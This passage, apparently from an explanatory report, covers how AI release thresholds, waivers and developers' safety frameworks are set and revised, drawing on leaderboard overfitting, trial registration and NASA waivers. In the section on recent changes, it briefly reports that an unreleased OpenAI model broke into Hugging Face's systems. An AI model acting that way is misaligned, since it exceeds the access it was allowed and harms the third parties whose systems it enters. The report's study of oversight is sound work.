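The number of submissions has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. With 10,000 test items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this expression by about 10%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the majority-vote attack grows with √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions could make it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below a constant times √(log(k)/n), so a more accurate method than the Ladder may be possible.

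The guarantee alone is too weak to protect a cut-off, though. With 10,000 items, 100 submissions and a five-point margin, the reported score is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, only to be within about 15 points of the true score. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as many items because of the cube root in the formula. But the formula covers the worst case, and the Ladder did much better in the simulation. Its scores stayed close to those from an independent test even when Blum and Hardt adapted the majority-vote attack to target it.

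For that simulation they used a version that sets its own margin. It reports a new best only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the previous best. This corresponds roughly to a 15% significance level, which is lenient, and they call the test mainly a rule of thumb because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

They also ran this version on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest to predict photo quality. It changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows mainly that the Ladder does no harm in such cases.

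The proof also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If five engineers each had their own Ladder and shared what they learned, the test would need about five times as many items, so a company should run one Ladder per project.

An owner shouldn't connect the Ladder directly to the gate. If the team's sixth submission scored 70, the Ladder would still report 90, because it tracks the best model, not the latest. Rounding also causes trouble, since the Ladder would report a jump from 86 to 89.1 as 90, which would seem to meet a 90% cut-off. It is safer to use the Ladder for practice runs on one hidden test set and keep a second set for the gate. Kaggle similarly used one part of the test for the public leaderboard and another for the final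 ranking. The owner can then replace the practice items at a scheduled review.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a related method, the reusable holdout. The team learns only that its results on the training data and the hidden data agree or, if they don't, receives a number with noise deliberately added.

### Heart trials before and after registration

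Medical researchers have had a version of the threshold file since about 2000. A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and researchers judge the treatment mainly by one, the *primary outcome*. If they can choose it after seeing the data, they can pick whichever makes the treatment look best. Public registries make this easier to detect because researchers have to record their primary outcome in a dated entry.

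*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the trials between 1970 and 2012, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

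In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos barely changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry funding was common in the later trials, but it should produce more positive results, not fewer. They thought a shortage of promising new drugs was unlikely because regulators had already approved all the treatments. They gave more weight to improvements in routine care, since a drug can do less for patients who are already well treated. The institute had also become more closely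 involved in running trials.

The study can't separate these explanations, because registration and the year 2000 divide the trials in exactly the same way. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow a conclusion about cause. The timing of registration is another weakness. Their table shows that 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so those researchers registered before publication but could not have done so at the start. The fall from 57% to 8% is large enough to make registration a plausible part of the explanation, but the study can't show how large a part.

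### Registered outcomes that journals didn't enforce

Registering outcomes doesn't stop researchers from reporting different ones. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that call for authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any change. The team compared each trial's published outcomes with the plan from before the trial started, using the registry entry if they couldn't find a protocol. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change.

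The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of those 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
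|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (online) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The 87% figure may overstate the problem, because one missing secondary outcome is enough for a trial to count. By a stricter measure, 19% of trials left out at least one planned primary outcome entirely. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusions, and they studied only prominent journals over a short period. But they published all their coding for authors and editors to check, and learned of just two errors among 756 discrepancies.

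Some editors defended their practice. *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That is true, but CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them. The *New England Journal* said that it had never required authors to follow CONSORT, that it lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the planned and reported outcomes themselves. That comparison had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and they had found that the published reports gave plenty of space to unplanned outcomes.

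In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from 20 teams of trial researchers. One team argued that it had fixed its outcomes before learning which patients had received which treatment. This argument has some force, because researchers who haven't seen the results can't choose the most flattering one. But outsiders can't easily check what the team had seen, and its trial had several conflicting lists of "pre-specified" outcomes in different places.

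A registry without enforcement is like a threshold file that the gate never reads. The public record allowed Goldacre and colleagues to find the discrepancies, but only after publication, and they had no power to correct them. An automatic gate compares the model's results with the threshold every time and can block the promotion, but only if the threshold is exact. Matching a trial report to its plan took hours, partly because both were in prose, and someone would have to do the same work to apply a threshold of 90% "on recent fraud". A company also needs a single official copy of each threshold, so that nobody can choose between versions.

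### What the lock cannot stop

Whoever administers the system can usually switch off its protections. On GitHub, for example, administrators can bypass the standard rules for protecting files unless the company turns on a setting that applies the rules to them too. Dual authorisation makes this harder, and NIST also recommends logging every use of special privileges and regularly reviewing who still needs them. A company may want some way round the gate in an emergency, but using it should leave a record that the administrator can't erase. The company could send the log's latest fingerprint each day to someone outside, such as the adviser to the six-person firm described earlier. If anyone later rewrote the log, its fingerprints would no longer match the adviser's copies.

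The lock also doesn't ensure that the test data are good. The fingerprint reveals edits made after the owner approved the test set, but not problems that were already there. If the building team prepares the labelled payments for the fraud test and leaves out the confusing ones, the owner may approve and lock an easy test. The fingerprint also doesn't reveal leaks, because someone can copy the hidden items into the training data without changing the original file. The owner therefore needs to control where the items come from and who can read them, and should add new items regularly. A model that does much better on the old items than on equally hard new ones may have been trained on the old ones.

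A badly chosen measure is the hardest problem to fix with software, because the gate will enforce it as strictly as a good one. In one of the two later heart trials that found a benefit, the primary outcome was the thickness of an artery wall, which is easier to measure than heart attacks or deaths. The treatment worked on that measure, but Kaplan and Irvin note that it didn't reduce deaths or cardiovascular events, and that the treated patients had significantly more adverse events. The researchers had registered that outcome before publication and reported it as planned, so a gate that checked only the primary outcome would have passed the treatment.

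## Exceptions and urgent releases

A fixed release threshold will sometimes block a model that ought to be released. Suppose criminals find a way past the online shop's fraud model and start stealing $50,000 a day. The building team has a replacement that stops the new fraud but scores 89% on the standard test, against a cut-off of 90%. Keeping the old model until the replacement gains another percentage point would cost far more than that point is worth.

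If the gate allows no exceptions, people will look for a way round it, such as switching it off or calling the replacement a minor update. A waiver lets through only the current model, whereas lowering the cut-off to 89 would also let through every later model that scores 89.

Repeated waivers can lower the threshold in practice. If the company grants one to every model that scores between 87 and 90, its real cut-off is 87, even though the threshold file still lists 90. Nobody has had to propose or defend that change, and an auditor who reads only the file won't see it.

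### How NASA came to accept damage

NASA lost two space shuttle crews after years of accepting damage that its own design rules did not allow. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to erode them. Engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981, and again after later flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers began to treat some erosion as acceptable.

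In 1985 gas burned through a sealing ring in a space shuttle booster joint and damaged the backup ring. The manager of the booster project imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was dealt with, but then waived it for every flight that followed, up to and including Challenger's in January 1986, when a joint failed and seven people died. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that NASA had no system requiring all levels of management to consider such waivers. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, wrote that the criteria in flight reviews "often develop a gradually decreasing strictness", because people accept an earlier safe flight as an argument for taking the same risk again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance.

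The same thing happened with the space shuttle's foam insulation. NASA's requirements did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could hit the spacecraft, but the tank lost foam on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which investigators had pictures. Managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven.

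The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also counted the waivers NASA had granted for shuttle items in the most critical categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle, either alone or together with the failure of a backup. Of 4,222 such items, 3,233 (77%) had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Many may have been reasonable, since NASA could not redesign every part. But with that many exceptions, a reader could learn little from the written requirements about the risks NASA was actually taking.

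The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, so a project could not relabel damage as routine. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists called warrant holders. NASA soon replaced the warrant holders with engineering, safety and medical staff at its field centres, who hold technical authority and report through a chain of command outside the project. If they disagree with a project manager, they can take the dispute as far as NASA's administrator.

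The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching Discovery because more foam might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely. Unlike the O-ring waivers, this exception had two senior objections on record and a named person who answered for it. But Griffin was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired, so the person making the final decision still had a deadline to meet.

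All 22 flights after Columbia returned their crews safely, although the first shed a large piece of foam and NASA then stopped flying for a year. This record is weak evidence that the new authority worked. Before the reform, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit, which could also have made flights safer. The 2006 dispute is better evidence because the objections reached NASA's leadership before the launch.

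### What a waiver needs

An AI company can build the lessons into the waiver form. The table uses the replacement fraud model as its example.

| Part of the waiver | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver outside the building team | The shop's head of risk, after reading the threshold owner's opinion | The team excuses its own model |
| Written reason | One point short, while the current fraud costs $50,000 a day | Nobody can later judge whether the reason was good |
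| Limits on use | Only payments over $200, with staff checking every blocked payment | The model's weakness affects every customer |
| Expiry date | 30 days | A temporary exception becomes permanent |
| Running count | Second waiver under this threshold this year | Each exception looks like the first |
| Automatic review | No fourth waiver until the owner has reviewed the threshold | Waivers replace the threshold |

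The Columbia board wanted the owner of a requirement to also grant any waivers of it. The owner understands the requirement's purpose, but may defend it too stubbornly when the test is at fault. In a company, a senior executive outside the team building the model can decide on waivers instead, as long as the owner's opinion is recorded first.

A waiver should explain why waiting would be worse than releasing the model with its known fault. An earlier waiver isn't a sufficient reason, because each exception would then justify the next, just as NASA used each safe shuttle flight to justify another exception.

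A waiver's expiry date should have a consequence if the model still hasn't passed. JPMorgan kept using its new risk model for months although nobody had completed the required fixes. When a waiver expires before the model has passed, the company should have to return to the previous model or another fallback named in the waiver. A renewal should count as a new waiver, or a company could keep a failing model in service for years and report only one exception. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies, so an expiring waiver makes no sense for that kind of release.

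Exceptions should be counted per threshold, not per model or team. The invented record below covers a customer-service model that must answer 90% of test questions correctly.

| Month | Score | Promoted by | Complaints per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90.2 | Pass | 4.1 |
| February | 89.5 | Waiver 1 | 4.0 |
| April | 89.0 | Waiver 2 | 4.2 |
| May | 88.5 | Waiver 3 | 4.1 |
| August | 88.9 | Waiver 4 | 4.0 |
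| September | 88.0 | Waiver 5 | 5.2 |
| November | 87.4 | Waiver 6 | 6.0 |
| December | 87.0 | Waiver 7 | 6.6 |

Only one model in eight met the threshold, and by December the company was using a cut-off of 87 or lower. Each waiver looked harmless because no model scored more than 0.9 points below the one before it.

With a limit of three waivers, the company would have had to stop granting them in May. At the scheduled review in July, the owner would have seen that the three waived models drew about as many complaints as the one that passed. If the samples were large enough to trust, the owner could have lowered the cut-off to 88.5. The August model would then have passed without a waiver, and the last three, which annoyed customers most, would have failed.

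A limit of three waivers will rarely be reached by accident if the threshold is good. If one model in ten deserves a waiver, for unrelated reasons, the chance of three or more waivers in eight promotions is about 4%. If half the models need one, the chance is about 86%.

Like any other early review, the automatic review shouldn't be able to loosen the threshold. Otherwise, a team could collect three waivers to trigger a review and seek a looser threshold. But the review should be able to stop further waivers.

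### Using a model before the tests are finished

An urgently needed model may still be in testing, rather than have failed a test. The Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators allow for this in SR 26-2, their 2026 guidance on model risk. They expect a bank to validate a model before first using it, but accept that "an urgent business need" may require it to start sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people what they are, and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

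Limiting a model's use can greatly reduce the harm if it makes more errors than expected. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 payments a day and expects a new fraud model to block 1% of them wrongly. If the true rate is 3%, the model will wrongly block 4,200 payments in two weeks of full use. If the shop uses the model on only 5% of payments, that number falls to 210.

The guidance is incomplete as a waiver rule. The agencies name no approver for early use and set no deadline for finishing the validation. They say good documentation helps a bank track exceptions, but they don't ask for a limit on how many it makes. A bank could follow the advice and still leave a model unvalidated for years. An AI company that adopts this allowance for early use should add an expiry date and count each use as a waiver. It should also decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the model, because a bad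 result will be harder to accept once customers depend on the product.

Developers of frontier models can also have urgent reasons to release early. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers that may not last. A developer could use this argument to justify the early release of a model capable of hacking. General release would give attackers the same tool before anyone knew whether the safeguards worked. The developer could achieve much of the benefit by giving access only to a few vetted security teams.

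### Relaxing safeguards because of a rival

Some developers have written an exception for competition into their safety frameworks. The argument is that strict safeguards on a developer's own model may not make the world much safer if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Risk measured against a baseline in this way is called *marginal risk*, while a model's total risk is its *absolute risk*.

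*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. The table shows the position in October 2025.

| Developer | How other companies' models could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures |
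| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival developed or released a comparable system without comparable protection |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security levels if its model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a threat would not materialise without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including models with published weights |
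| Amazon | It considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon built the comparison into the assessment itself. When a rival releases a dangerous model, their own models add less to what is already available, so they become easier to release, with no waiver or change to the text. Read literally, Meta's definition oddly implies that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the threat would materialise with only one of them.

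### OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's approval rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows an exception to its normal rule when a rival has developed or released a system at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own requirements for that type of capability if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and if OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and shares information to support that claim. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

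Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers cases where the company finds that the industry's overall risk is high but justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals. Its Risk Report, published every three to six months, must then describe the rivals' capabilities and safeguards and explain how much they influenced the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. If the comparison plays "a major role", the board must also approve it, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

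| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the comparison can justify | Weaker safeguards for one type of capability | Going ahead although the industry's overall risk is high |
| Lower limit | More protection than the rival, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | No limit tied to the rival, but a promise to keep existing chemical and biological protections |
| Approval | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The board and the trust, if the comparison plays a major role |
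| Public record | Acknowledgement and supporting information | A report with some redactions |
| Expiry date | None | None, but a new report follows within six months |

OpenAI's clause is stricter about what the company may do, and Anthropic's is stricter about who has to agree. Neither includes a running count of waivers, and each has a gap that could let a comparison with other companies bypass the full procedure. OpenAI also lists the risk from other companies' deployments among the factors its safety group considers when judging any safeguards, so a rival's weak protections could influence an ordinary decision without a public acknowledgement. At Anthropic, someone has to decide whether the comparison played a major or minor role. The policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also one of the two people whose approval would be enough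 if the role was minor.

Anthropic also uses comparison with competitors to tighten its requirements. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary.

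### Changes since these texts appeared

Williams and colleagues trace Anthropic's exception to the company's first policy, in 2023, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with the broader clause in the table of six developers. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and stopped promising to act alone on its recommendations for the whole industry. That rewrite also added the approval rule. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in July, and its change log lists no change to the rule. But an April revision strengthened the trust, which can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

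OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force, but it may not be for long. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance, and it has no such clause. At the time, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices.

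### Collective action or a race to the bottom

The case for these clauses rests on a collective-action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little unless the others show it too. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

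The argument is strongest for misuse, where a criminal refused by one model can go to another. The careful developer's safeguards stop nobody if every would-be attacker would switch to the rival's unprotected model, but they still stop any who would not. Williams and colleagues doubt that all attackers would switch, because some won't know which model is the most dangerous and others will find that model hard to use. An attacker might also do more damage with two unprotected models than with one, since the models may have different strengths.

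The argument is much weaker for accidents. Bad medical advice harms the people who receive it, so a second chatbot that gives it puts more people at risk. A second model also adds to the risk of loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second with the same independent chance raises the total to almost 2%.

A developer also has to know that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues point out that companies keep some protections secret, that outsiders can't see all of them by using the model, and that developers struggle to measure even their own. A company under pressure to release could easily overrate its own safeguards and underrate a rival's. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation is sensible, but it may be impossible to meet without the rival's help.

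Even accurate comparisons can lead to a race to the bottom, because the least careful developer sets the standard. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective slows the race but doesn't stop it, since a company can keep such a promise with safeguards only slightly better than a rival's very poor ones. Small increases in risk also compound. If ten successive decisions each raise the total risk by 3%, which a company might not consider meaningful, the total rises by 34%. Williams and colleagues add that a company could find it hard to defend itself in court after removing a safeguard against a danger it had already recognised.

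Events in 2026 showed that a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic had just said that its own most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Anthropic announced its own six-week delay in November. But a pause of a few weeks harms a company much less than a year in which rivals sell better models, and the clauses were written for the longer wait.

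Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that developers need a common rule for a problem they share. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. OpenAI calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. An outside body could also compare two rivals' confidential safeguards, which neither company can do alone. Until such a body exists, a developer that cites a rival's conduct could at least treat its decision as a waiver, with an expiry date and a published count of such waivers.

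## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind change their thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 it said it was rewriting the second. Google DeepMind published three versions of its framework between May 2024 and September 2025. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because the first thresholds were guesses about models that nobody had built yet. But these companies write, change and apply their own thresholds, so it matters who has to approve a change, whether a model's release depends on it, and whether outsiders can see it.

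### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. This resembles the arrangement in which a model's builders propose changes and someone else approves them. Here, the board is the threshold owner.

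The board has less say over releases. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or release. The board and the trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if a comparison with rivals played a major role.

The people who apply the rule have a lot of power because the rule is loose. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its thresholds describe a dangerous ability but set no fixed test set, procedure or cut-off. The company asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and the chief executive and the officer judge that argument.

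The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives reports that someone has broken it. Ideally, a company would divide these jobs among different people. Anthropic has added some protection by letting staff report a breach to another executive who doesn't work for the officer, and by having a board member who can receive complaints about the officer. The board also gets a quarterly update on all such reports.

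### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss any decisions to start using new models internally since the last report, and whether they still seem reasonable. It must list noteworthy departures from the safeguards it had described. A threshold owner would want much the same records for a scheduled review. However, Anthropic commits to publishing within a range of months rather than on a set date, so it could publish a report before or after a difficult launch. The reports also assess models, not thresholds,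 and the policy sets no date for reviewing whether the thresholds are still right.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies more on arguments than on test scores. Its case about misaligned models rests on eight main claims, most of them graded in words. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if such misalignment exists. Critics can challenge each claim separately, which is an advantage over a single score. But nobody has fixed in advance how likely a disaster would have to be for the conclusion to change. The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which may share blind spots with the models being assessed.

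Anthropic must commission a full external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions would stop readers from judging the report's conclusions. The trust can demand a review in other cases. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them, which deals with part of the problem in Gujarat, where polluting plants picked their own auditors. The timing is weaker, because reviewers get the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, within a week of the board receiving it. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board finishes its own.

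About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that the board approved a new threshold and that the company published it on time, but doesn't judge whether the threshold was strict enough.

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic logs its changes by date and usually gives a reason. The table lists the main changes. In the last column, "looser" also covers changes that reduce scrutiny.

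| Date and version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | Full testing every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Looser |
| October 2024 (2.0) | A written case that the model is far from a threshold, instead of tests fixed in advance | The best tests change too often for the board to approve each one | Mixed |
| October 2024 (2.0) | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Such models could outpace efforts to assess them | Tighter |
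| March 2025 (2.1) | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Mixed |
| May 2025 (2.2) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The relevant dangers don't call for it | Looser |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Stricter safeguards become recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic adds Risk Reports and public goals | One company can't control the total risk | Looser on release, tighter on reporting |
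| 2 April 2026 (3.1) | New definition of the AI research threshold | Readers found the old one unclear | Looser than one reading of the old text |
| 29 April 2026 (3.2) | Trust can demand external reviews | None logged | Tighter |
| May 2026 (3.3) | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Unclear |
| July 2026 (3.4) | AI research threshold revised again, fewer staff see unredacted reports, and Anthropic must disclose redactions | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive | Mixed |

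The five versions of 2026 came out an average of 34 days apart. None was scheduled in advance, so outsiders could not know when the next one would come or prepare comments on it.

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but version 3.4 remained the current policy. Two days earlier, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did so without issuing a new version of the policy. Version 3.1 had already made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but the company can also end such a pause at its own discretion.

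### A late test and a longer interval

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found four places where it had fallen short. It disclosed all of them, judged that they posed minimal risk, and changed the policy in response.

| Shortfall | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
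| It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it had to |
| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several answers | Began to track such gaps |
| In one domain, the tests weren't designed to show the required sixfold safety margin | Dropped the fixed margin in favour of informal estimates |

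In the first and last cases, Anthropic relaxed the rule that it had failed to meet. Its explanation for the longer interval is reasonable, since the delay gave staff time to improve the tests, and a thorough test twice a year may well reveal more than a hurried one every quarter. But an overrun of three days would justify only a grace period of a week or two. Doubling the interval allowed a model to improve for three more months before anyone had to test it fully.

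Anthropic could have kept the quarterly deadline for a short set of tests and required the full set twice a year, similar to the CBUAE's split for bank models. An independent threshold owner might have proposed this or agreed with Anthropic. The record doesn't show anyone outside the company's leadership arguing for the shorter interval.

The sixfold margin is a better case for revision. It was meant to ensure that models were tested well before they reached a dangerous level. Anthropic found that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence, so requiring one would have led to invented numbers.

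### A security standard narrowed before its first use

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote listing the attackers that the standard did not have to withstand. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The amended footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and also sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

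Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

The argument is plausible, but it doesn't depend on anything Anthropic learned in May 2025. Only seven months earlier, the company had clarified which attackers the standard covered, and it could have made the same case then. Making it a week before the standard took effect invites the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the original version in time. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, and Anthropic may have looked closely at the wording only when it was about to apply the standard.

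Under the stricter rule for loosening a standard described earlier, a new exclusion couldn't have applied to a model already in testing, as Opus 4 must have been. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release or grant a waiver. With a waiver, readers would have known that the model was being released without full protection against insiders, and Anthropic would have set a date for fixing that. The footnote instead removed the requirement permanently, for every later model at the same level.

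### The February 2026 rewrite

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0 listed what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most clearly on models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute.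 Anthropic itself plans to use protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Besides the Risk Reports, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. It says these are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

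Readers now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning but have fewer commitments to hold the company to. A critic who shows that the safeguards are inadequate can now say only that the company's argument is poor, whereas under the old policy the critic could say that Anthropic had promised to stop.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has had particular trouble with its threshold for models that automate AI research. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold in the rewrite, and it has redefined it twice since.

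In February, Anthropic set the threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder for a model to reach because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast.

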